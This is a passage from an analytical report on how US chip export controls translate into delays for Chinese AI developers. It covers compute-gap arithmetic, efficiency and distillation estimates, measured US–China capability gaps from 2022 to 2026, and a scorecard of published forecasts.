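The V4 figures suggest an even longer wait. A threefold rise in 16 months is about 2.2-fold a year, well below the fivefold growth in that example. At the slower rate, DeepSeek would not outgrow the same stock until around the end of 2028, even without new chips. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so the stock may run short much sooner. A firm that keeps its training runs modest can still put off the shortage for years, but its models will be smaller than those of its American rivals.

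### When a rented cluster is switched off

Most of this delay disappears when a developer loses rented chips. A sales ban leaves existing clusters running and blocks the purchase of a larger one, which the developer may not have needed for another two years. When an operator ends a rental, the developer loses a working cluster on a known day, along with the experiments and user services running on it.

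Any training run in progress stops too. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can in principle resume from the last copy on another cluster. That cluster has to be of similar size, and the developer has to adapt its software if the chips are of a different make. For a laboratory with few chips of its own, the first visible result may be a missed release rather than a weaker model. Z.ai's reported delay with its next flagship model came before any operator had reached the licence deadline.

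The 90-day grace period helps firms that were ready to start training. V3's 57-day training run would fit inside it with a month to spare, and a run of two to three months, as estimated for V4-Pro, would just fit if it had started on 19 November. A run that begins in January 2027 would probably still be going when the period ends on 17 February. If a laboratory loses its cluster that day and moves at once to another that is already running, it would finish its next complete model in mid-May, based on the shortest delay in the table. If it has to wait for Huawei chips and then install them, it would finish in early 2028, based on the typical figures.

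## How a shortage of chips turns into months of delay

How far the first model trained under a shortage will trail the American frontier depends on the size of the compute gap and on how fast the leaders are advancing, so the lag can't be inferred from the model's date alone.

### Converting a compute gap into months

Developers improve models by using more computing power and better methods. Analysts combine the two into a measure called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, its effective compute triples without any new chips.

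Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g a year on both sides, and the follower always has R times less of it than the leader. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. After d years it has grown g^d-fold, so the delay in years is

d = ln(R) / ln(g)

Training compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year (g = 15). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects a sixfold gap in 2027 without strict enforcement and a twelvefold gap with it. At this growth rate, those gaps mean delays of about 8 and 11 months. Each doubling of the gap adds only about three months, because effective compute doubles in that time.

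The formula also works backwards. The seven-month average lag that TIME reported would correspond to a gap in effective compute of nearly fivefold.

### The latest growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the fivefold growth rate for training compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models.

Efficiency is much harder to measure, and recent estimates are higher than the threefold figure, which comes from data on pre-training up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computing adds, and attributes the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate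 is a sixfold gain a year, but the estimates from the three families range from no gain to fiftyfold. A guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of two to fifty.

The table shows the delay in months under different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in efficiency | g | Sixfold gap | Twelvefold gap | Added by doubling |
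|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 4.1 |

The efficiency estimates vary widely, but the delay varies much less because it depends on the logarithm of g. Even at the extremes in the fourth and fifth rows, a sixfold gap causes a delay of about four to ten months.

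The last row shows what could happen if training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, which Epoch AI finds is the growth rate of the computing power of newly sold AI chips. The leading laboratories have grown faster than this partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on chip production within a few years. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, but they may also soon reach their economic limit. If growth slowed on both sides, a sixfold gap would mean a delay of almost eleven months instead of eight, even if Chinese firms had lost no chips. An observer could easily mistake the extra delay for an effect of the export rules.

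### When the compute gap keeps widening

The formula holds R constant, so the delay is constant too. If a rule cuts Chinese compute once, and Chinese compute then grows as fast as American compute, the delay lengthens once and then stays at its new length. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) tentatively attributed the steady capability gap to an overall compute gap that had probably not changed much either.

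The capability gap widens year after year only if the compute gap keeps growing. Suppose a follower's compute stopped growing while its methods kept improving threefold a year. Its effective compute would grow threefold a year and the leader's fifteenfold, so it would fall another seven months behind each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, while the frontier advances by 0.55. By that measure, a developer with fixed compute would lose a similar amount, between five and six months a year.

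Chinese compute is still growing, and the Institute for Progress forecast that the country's total supply would grow 1.9-fold a year. If Chinese training runs grew at the same rate, the delay would lengthen by about four months a year. These figures assume that the follower learns of every new method immediately and gets no help from the leader's models.

### Where the conversion goes wrong

Rhodium Group's ratio compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, but each model comes from one laboratory, which spends most of its compute on other things. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research compute that three developers spent on the final training runs of released models, using reported figures for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese start-ups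 MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only about 15 times as much on final runs. At 15-fold annual growth, the first ratio corresponds to a delay of 16 months and the second to 12 months. The comparison is rough because the accounting periods differ and some of the MiniMax compute figures are estimates. But it shows that a follower can keep its final run closer in size to the leader's by spending a larger share of its small budget on that run.

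Laboratories behind the frontier do not get every improvement in efficiency. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Such knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, staff changing employers and rediscovery by other laboratories.

Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), described in Epoch AI's newsletter, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6 times more efficient in a small run and 26 times more efficient in a run 30 times larger. A lab with less compute may therefore gain less from the next such change. The experiments used far less compute than commercial models do, so the effect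 at the frontier is uncertain.

DeepSeek's V3 model offers a rough test of how a chip gap converts to a delay. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that the main American companies probably had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. That gap converts to a delay of three to five months, but he judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. According to Heim and Huang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that his company needed four times the computing power for the same results, half of it because of weaker data efficiency. Multiplying the two disadvantages gives an eight- to twelvefold gap and a delay of 9 to 11 months, much nearer to Amodei's judgement. Both inputs are estimates by company heads with an interest in the matter, so the agreement may be partly luck.

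A follower can also save computing power by copying ideas the leader has already shown to work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI points out that even a laboratory that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models.

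MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure the advantage of coming second. MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found that the computing needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold each year between 2023 and 2025. It expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200. If efficiency improves 20-fold a year and computing grows fivefold, a sixfold gap in computing would mean a delay of less than five months, and a twelvefold gap a delay of six to seven months. If MIRI's central figure is right, the usual calculation overstates how far a determined follower would trail.

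Epoch AI expects frontier companies to use more and better AI in their research than followers can, which could instead widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. According to Globaia's summary of an October 2026 assessment, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to late 2025, mostly because AI was helping its researchers. METR considered the estimate very uncertain, and it fell to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models were included. If the leaders did speed up, the formula's assumption that both sides grow at the same rate would be wrong.

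### Why a trailing developer still makes visible progress

The access effect, by which a given capability gets cheaper, can be strong. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Meanwhile, the performance effect lets the richest developers build more capable models.

Suppose three developers with different budgets want to build a model with some new ability. The richest does it first. As methods improve, the second can do it too, and eventually the third, but by then the richest has a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities in less than a year.

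Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year, and he put V3 about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier. A training cost about eight times lower than theirs would therefore have been normal. He added that companies use such savings to train more capable models rather than to buy fewer chips, so American firms would use DeepSeek's methods in much larger runs. Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on a competitor's country, but his reasoning depends mainly on the fourfold rate, which falls within the range of later estimates.

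The follower does catch up where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. But when the best American models score close to full marks on a benchmark, a Chinese model can close the gap on that test while remaining well behind on harder work.

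### New training methods

A compute gap matters less in the first months of a new training method, when nobody is spending much on it. In 2024 developers began training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Amodei wrote that raising spending on this stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough at the time to produce huge gains. Any company with a good base model could afford that. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

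Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly. As companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and more, the base model would no longer be the only expensive part, and the compute gap would matter again. The steady capability gap that Epoch AI reported in April 2026 suggests this took longer than he expected. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicted that the fast gains would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

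Defenders of the lag argument can use this explanation for reasoning models, because the method's early gains took little compute, which explains why R1 came so soon. The same could happen with another new method. But if they gave this explanation for every strong Chinese model, they would have to show each time that the early gains took little compute.

### Distillation

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a developer can distil a stronger model without its owner's permission. The developer can have the stronger model write training data, extract its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from existing data, or have it grade the weaker model's answers during training. The stronger model runs on American servers, so the developer's own chips stay free for other work.

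Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of carrying out more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models by imitation. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek taught R1 by imitation with examples containing only 6.4 billion tokens. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of tokens does not show how much their models gained.

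Epoch AI thinks distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Its evidence is patchy. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition test, and an Alibaba Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 72.6 per cent with slightly fewer active parameters. A much smaller Qwen model scored only 28.9 per cent, so a developer cannot shrink a model indefinitely without losing ability. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on other work.

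At 15-fold annual growth, if distillation cut the computing needed to a third, it would shorten the delay by about five months, whatever the size of the compute gap. A sixfold gap would then cause a delay of three months instead of eight, and a twelvefold gap six months instead of eleven. Doubling the gap would still add three months. Distillation at a constant level can therefore make the capability gap look small, but that gap will still widen as the compute gap grows unless followers distil more effectively every year.

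American companies have made distillation harder. Many now hide their models' reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that methods for evading its controls changed as it added protections. In April 2026 the White House published a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by mainly Chinese entities and outlined planned help for American companies. A day earlier, a House committee had approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

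It is unclear how well these defences will work. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Leading companies could also keep their best models private, leaving followers to learn from weaker ones.

If the defences against distillation did work, the capability gap could widen by several months while the compute gap stayed the same. Supporters of the chip rules might then credit them with an effect that came from closing accounts. According to CNAS, analysts could not easily separate the two effects, because they would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do better on science and software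 tests than on tests of abstract reasoning, which is consistent with either heavy distillation or a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills.

### The order in which signs should appear

Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make its flagship product but at a higher cost and with less room to try new designs. A laboratory short of chips will probably start with the cuts that hurt its next model least, then make more damaging ones.

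| Sign, in expected order | Where outsiders could see it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rental prices and rationed service | Price lists, usage limits, waiting lists | A jump in demand |
| Fewer experiments | Company filings, staff statements | Copying what already works |
| Postponed releases | Missed dates, longer intervals between models | A failed run or a change of chip |
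| Smaller models | Published weights and technical reports | Better methods, or a wish to cut costs |
| A wider capability gap | Benchmarks over several releases | Less distillation, or slower growth in compute on both sides |

Rental prices for chips can rise before a rule takes effect, because buyers who expect a shortage try to secure capacity early. AI firms can ration service almost as quickly by limiting each user or raising prices. Rising demand has the same effects, so prices that rise faster for Chinese customers than for customers elsewhere would be better evidence that the export rules are the cause.

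Denain and Wu's figures show why laboratories are likely to cut experiments next. Z.ai could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting its other research compute by about 14 per cent, and MiniMax could have done so with a 29 per cent cut. A laboratory can therefore keep enlarging its main run for a while after its chip supply stops growing. Its progress slows later, because the experiments it gives up would have produced its next gains in efficiency. Outsiders rarely see these cuts. If a company's accounts showed a rising share of compute spending going to final runs, that would be a hint, but it could also mean that the company was learning more from its rivals.

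When a laboratory has no more chips to move from other work, it can train for longer. The same run takes twice as long on half the chips, so the laboratory delays the release before it makes the model smaller. A developer that rents its chips may reach this stage at once. If the delay becomes too long, the laboratory trains a smaller model. Observers can check this when a Chinese firm publishes a model's weights, which show its size, and the number of training tokens.

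The capability gap should widen last. Even doubling the compute gap adds only about three months to it, which is hard to see in the data. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of frontier progress. They included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so differences among American companies can be as large as the expected effect.

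Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a sudden change in the pace of progress. In simulations it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the cases with no change. One weak Chinese release, or one strong American one, would therefore be poor evidence that the gap is widening. Good evidence would require the gap to stay wider over several releases from more than one Chinese laboratory.

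## The measured gap and the dated forecasts, 2022 to 2026

The 2026 estimates of the capability gap range from three to about eight months. The organisations behind them used different tests, compared different models and converted scores into months in different ways, so whether a forecast proves correct can depend on the measure used.

### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By that measure, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. TIME's seven-month figure is the same average, based on scores through December 2025.

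To express a lag in months, an analyst has to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Two models rarely score exactly the same, and companies release them weeks or months apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count from the next American model above the Chinese score, which understates the lag, or from the next one below, which overstates it. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

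The measured lag can depend heavily on whether it is counted from an American model's release or its announcement. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3. The American model scoring just above it was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, which makes the lag a little over three months, but had announced it the previous December, which makes the lag seven months.

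The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the Qwen model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. The lower end is about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the upper end is above xAI's Grok 4, released two weeks before the Qwen model. The interval alone is therefore consistent with a lag of almost nothing to five months or more.

### The gap up to the end of 2025

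The 14-month maximum probably dates from 2023 or early 2024, when Chinese firms had not yet matched OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. If that dating is right, the gap was widest around the time Chinese firms could still lawfully buy the A800 and H800, and it narrowed after the October 2023 revision stopped those sales. This is consistent with the lag argument, because the firms kept the chips they had bought. But in that case a lack of chips is unlikely to explain the widest gap so far. Chinese firms were probably still working out methods that OpenAI had not published.

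Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, recorded a similar narrowing on individual tests. In 2023 the leading Chinese models were nearly 20 percentage points behind the best American one on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. According to Scientific American, the 2025 edition found that the American lead in quality had disappeared. However, MMLU has a maximum score, which can hide differences between the strongest models, and Epoch AI still estimated that Chinese models were several months behind.

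The gap then widened sharply in the second half of 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and counts months from the release of the first American model in its list that scored at least as high.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best American score at the time | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | 147.4 (Grok 4) | 2.2 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 5.3 | 7 |
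| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 9.4 | 7.5 |

The three Chinese scores are almost the same, while the American frontier rose by more than six points in under five months. This widening did not last, but an observer in December 2025 could reasonably have taken it for the divergence that the lag argument predicts. Two years had passed since the October 2023 revision, and American firms had been installing Blackwell chips for most of a year.

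### Readings taken in 2026

Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the closed frontier models by an average of four months and eight points. An earlier Epoch AI calculation put the lag at three months and about seven points. These figures only approximate the gap between the US and China, since OpenAI has published an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

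The lag in months is also shorter than the gap in points would suggest. In 2025 the American frontier gained about seven points in the seven months between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. At that pace, an eight-point gap would equal a lag of about eight months instead of four. American progress may have sped up, or the counting method may understate the lag by dating it from the next higher-scoring model.

In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) presented Stanford's new AI Index as showing near parity between the United States and China. Two days later, Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that the best Chinese models were behind "by several months or more". Chan saw a clear American lead across mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Both descriptions can be right, because models that are several months behind can still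 score close to the leaders.

Government evaluators disagree about the direction of change. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 in the spring. An online discussion of its findings is titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant thought DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public benchmarks and that V4 did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on held-out tasks, which the evaluator keeps private so developers can't prepare for them. They also pointed out that only the US government can run those tests, and would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion. A forum thread is weak evidence for what CAISI found, so the eight-month figure deserves less weight than the other readings.

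The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the gap narrowing. According to NDTV, it judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be comparable to closed frontier models that had come out four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had estimated a gap of six to ten months. The British and American estimates for V4 are a month apart at their closest, but the American agency reportedly found Chinese models falling further behind.

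By August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post about Z.ai's next model, described American companies that had a commanding lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". It did not consider distillation the main reason.

The most recent figures come from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware article of 27 November. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, almost exactly the long-run average gap it has measured. Mozilla put the gap at three to six months. On an index from the research company Artificial Analysis, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

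Part of the sudden widening to that 18-point difference probably comes from a change in the index. Early in 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2. *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes the index at that time as a weighted average of ten evaluations that concentrate on economically useful work. Artificial Analysis has since changed its method. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, scored 47 on the old index, the same score its newer model got on the new one. Unless Moonshot made no progress in most of a year, the new index is harder, which spreads the models' scores further apart.

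These tests would also show a real gap, since weaker models can no longer score well on easy questions. Finding when an American model first scored 47 on the new version would allow the 18 points to be converted into months. Without that date, the comparison shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind in November 2026, but not whether Chinese models had fallen further behind since the spring.

Epoch AI has also moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Its *Our latest work* lists the report of the change, dated 4 November 2026. Scores from before and after the change are comparable only if Epoch AI has recalculated the old ones.

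| Period or date | Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Stanford AI Index | Best models on MMLU | Nearly 20 percentage points |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models on the ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 6 to 10 months |
| Early 2026 | Artificial Analysis, old method | GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 points |
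| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months, 8 points |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models | About 8 months, at second hand |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro against closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Late November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new method | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points |

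Apart from CAISI's, the estimates of the gap in months show no sign of a lasting change since 2023. They range from about four months to ten, and different evaluators' estimates at any one time differ by as much as the estimates have moved over three years.

### Forecasts about chips

Defenders of the rules quote Amodei's January 2025 essay more readily than any other forecast. His company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese laboratories and would gain if they had fewer chips. His one prediction of a widening gap is in a footnote and concerns chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, a third to a half as many as xAI had in its Colossus cluster, and he expected that difference to "grow greatly on the next generation of clusters" because of the export controls.

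The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites appears to have grown, as he expected. A report of 6 November 2026 on Epoch AI's list estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a fourteenfold difference. This is not fully comparable with the earlier figure, which covered all of DeepSeek's chips rather than a single site. Chinese firms could also rent large clusters abroad.

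If the footnote were a forecast about models, it would have been wrong so far, because Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in autumn 2026, no wider than the seven to ten months he gave for V3.

The essay also predicted that companies would probably build AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, using millions of chips. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. That forecast is not due until the end of 2027. In autumn 2026, Chinese firms together had between 4.6 and 6 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, so China as a whole has met his threshold. But he expected several American companies to have millions of chips each, and no public estimate puts any single Chinese firm at that level.

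Amodei also doubted that smuggling could supply chips on that scale. He thought $1 billion of trade could be hidden but $10 billion would be hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. SemiAnalysis estimates that well over a million chips were smuggled, while Epoch AI's median estimate is under a million, so his claim about a million chips is wrong only if SemiAnalysis is closer to the truth. The trade left traces in customs statistics, which gives some support to the view that it can't be fully hidden.

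### Forecasts about models

In 2025 Heim estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's total compute and expected it to keep a large lead. That forecast has held up on estimates by Epoch AI and Rhodium Group. He also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. They did not on the ECI, where DeepSeek-V3.2 ended the year more than nine points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but the prediction was arguably nearly right on the AI Index, which showed near parity. Heim added that the controls "may eventually bite harder" if training clusters kept growing, but he gave no date, so that forecast can't be scored.

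Xu's forecast of October 2024 is easier to test because its title names the year. On the ECI and in AISI's estimates, the gap was no wider in 2026 than in 2025. CAISI's reported finding suggests a wider gap, but it is the weakest evidence of the three. A strong American release could still widen the gap in the last four weeks of the year, though one release would not amount to a lasting divergence.

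Somala estimated that the export rules would take one to two years to have their full effect, which meant by late 2025. The gap widened just in time to fit that estimate, but the widening had disappeared by mid-2026. If by full effect Somala meant weaker Chinese models, the estimate was too short.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a guest commentary from July 2025, found no significant capability gap between American and Chinese models on benchmarks. It said American firms might build far larger clusters over the next year or two and train significantly better systems, but that the trend of the previous three years suggested otherwise. This forecast allows for either outcome, so neither would prove it wrong. More usefully, the commentary cited media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in badly run data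 centres, which would mean that access to chips was not the only constraint on Chinese firms.

Critics of the rules have mostly described the past rather than made forecasts. Brookings suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, but gave no date or measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) came closest to saying that the gap had closed for good, writing in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* in July 2026 that three years of restrictions "did not open a durable Chinese gap; in fact, the gap narrowed". AISI's figures support that as a description of the first half of 2026.

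Graylin and Rosenwasser also pointed to OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The Chinese open-weight share of its traffic rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. That shows how popular cheap, freely available models have become, but it is poor evidence that the capability gap has closed, because users often choose a model that is good enough over the best one. They also gave no date by which a durable gap should have appeared if they were wrong.

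Chan testified to the committee that controls had slowed China in the near term but were unlikely to halt its progress in the long run. Hardly anyone on either side would dispute this middle position, and no measurement could refute it.

Tang Jie, head of Z.ai, made a bolder claim. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Fable 5 was available by 12 June, so if the existing gap of four to seven months holds, a Chinese model would match it between mid-October 2026 and mid-January 2027. Both forecasts are close to what that gap implies, with Tang's nearer the shorter end. None of the measurements above compares a Chinese model directly with Fable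 5, and Tang's company has since fallen behind its schedule.

| Author | Date | Claim | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | October 2024 | The gap between American and Chinese AI widens in 2026 | End of 2026 | Missed so far on the ECI and AISI's figures; CAISI's reported finding disagrees |
| Amodei | January 2025 | The chip gap grows greatly on the next clusters | Next generation of clusters | Met |
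| Amodei | January 2025 | Access to millions of chips decides whether China has the most powerful AI | 2026–2027 | Not yet due |
| Brookings | January 2025 | Controls may be speeding up Chinese progress | None | Too vague |
| Heim | 2025 | Chinese models match American ones | End of 2025 | Missed on the ECI; close on the AI Index |
| Heim | 2025 | The United States keeps a large lead in total compute | None, but testable each year | Met so far |
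| Somala | 2025 | Controls take one to two years to have their full effect | Late 2025 at the latest | Missed, if the effect is on models |
| AI Frontiers | July 2025 | The chip gap may grow and improve American models, or may not | Mid-2027 | Too vague |
| Chan | April 2026 | Controls slow China but do not halt it in the long run | None | Too vague |
| Tang Jie | June 2026 | A Chinese model matches Fable sooner than early 2027 | Before early 2027 | Not yet due |
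| Graylin and Rosenwasser | July 2026 | Denial does not open a durable gap | None | Too vague |

Forecasts of compute have been more accurate than forecasts of model capability. Heim expected Chinese models to catch up and Xu expected them to fall behind, but the gap stayed roughly the same. A model's capability depends on more than its developer's stock of chips, so it is harder to predict, even with accurate chip numbers.

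### The signs of November 2026

Companies began to report trouble as soon as the remote-access rule appeared. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already late with its next flagship model. Moonshot warned of longer gaps between releases if it lost all overseas computing, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Martin Lau of Tencent warned investors on 18 November of delays to a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. He also thought its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, according to the Hindustan Times.

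Lau's statement is about a model's release date, so outsiders can check it when the next Hunyuan appears. Wu's is about capacity, which could shrink for a long time before any Qwen model was late. Wu has also said that Alibaba is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If that model disappoints, observers will have to decide whether the cause was the shortage of Nvidia chips or the difficulty of switching to Alibaba's.

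Suppliers and lenders reacted more quickly than the rule required. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. VietnamPlus' *Khoảng cách công nghệ AI Mỹ-Trung Quốc có thể nới rộng*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that specialised cloud companies had been told they could not buy Nvidia chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule allows rentals below its threshold, so if sellers apply the stricter condition, small Chinese laboratories will lose access that BIS left open.

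Domestic chip supply offers little immediate relief. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. He expected new model releases to slow significantly, and more severely in the following months. The large platforms could fall back on their own data centres, but start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals.

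The H200s held in Hong Kong could have a larger effect. According to the same article, Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter the mainland, and their compute equals half of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent in advanced clusters.

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that developers were worried but not yet depressed, though he called the rule and the American action against distillation together a "total lockdown" in the short term. Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology firm, said companies building applications had hardly noticed, because few of them train their own models.

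Forecasts of a wider gap followed within days. Ahmed reports a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if American companies succeed in curbing distillation. Nick Patience, who covers AI at the research firm Futurum, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to widen throughout 2027, until Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can supply enough chips. He thinks the largest training runs will be affected most, such as the one Z.ai is planning for a three-trillion-parameter model. Smaller open-weight models should be affected much less at first, because Chinese firms may have enough computing power in China to train them.

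Even Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying the gap "could persist for quite some time". Xiang blamed the cost of building large training clusters, but thought China could keep up or do better in making AI cheap and widely available.

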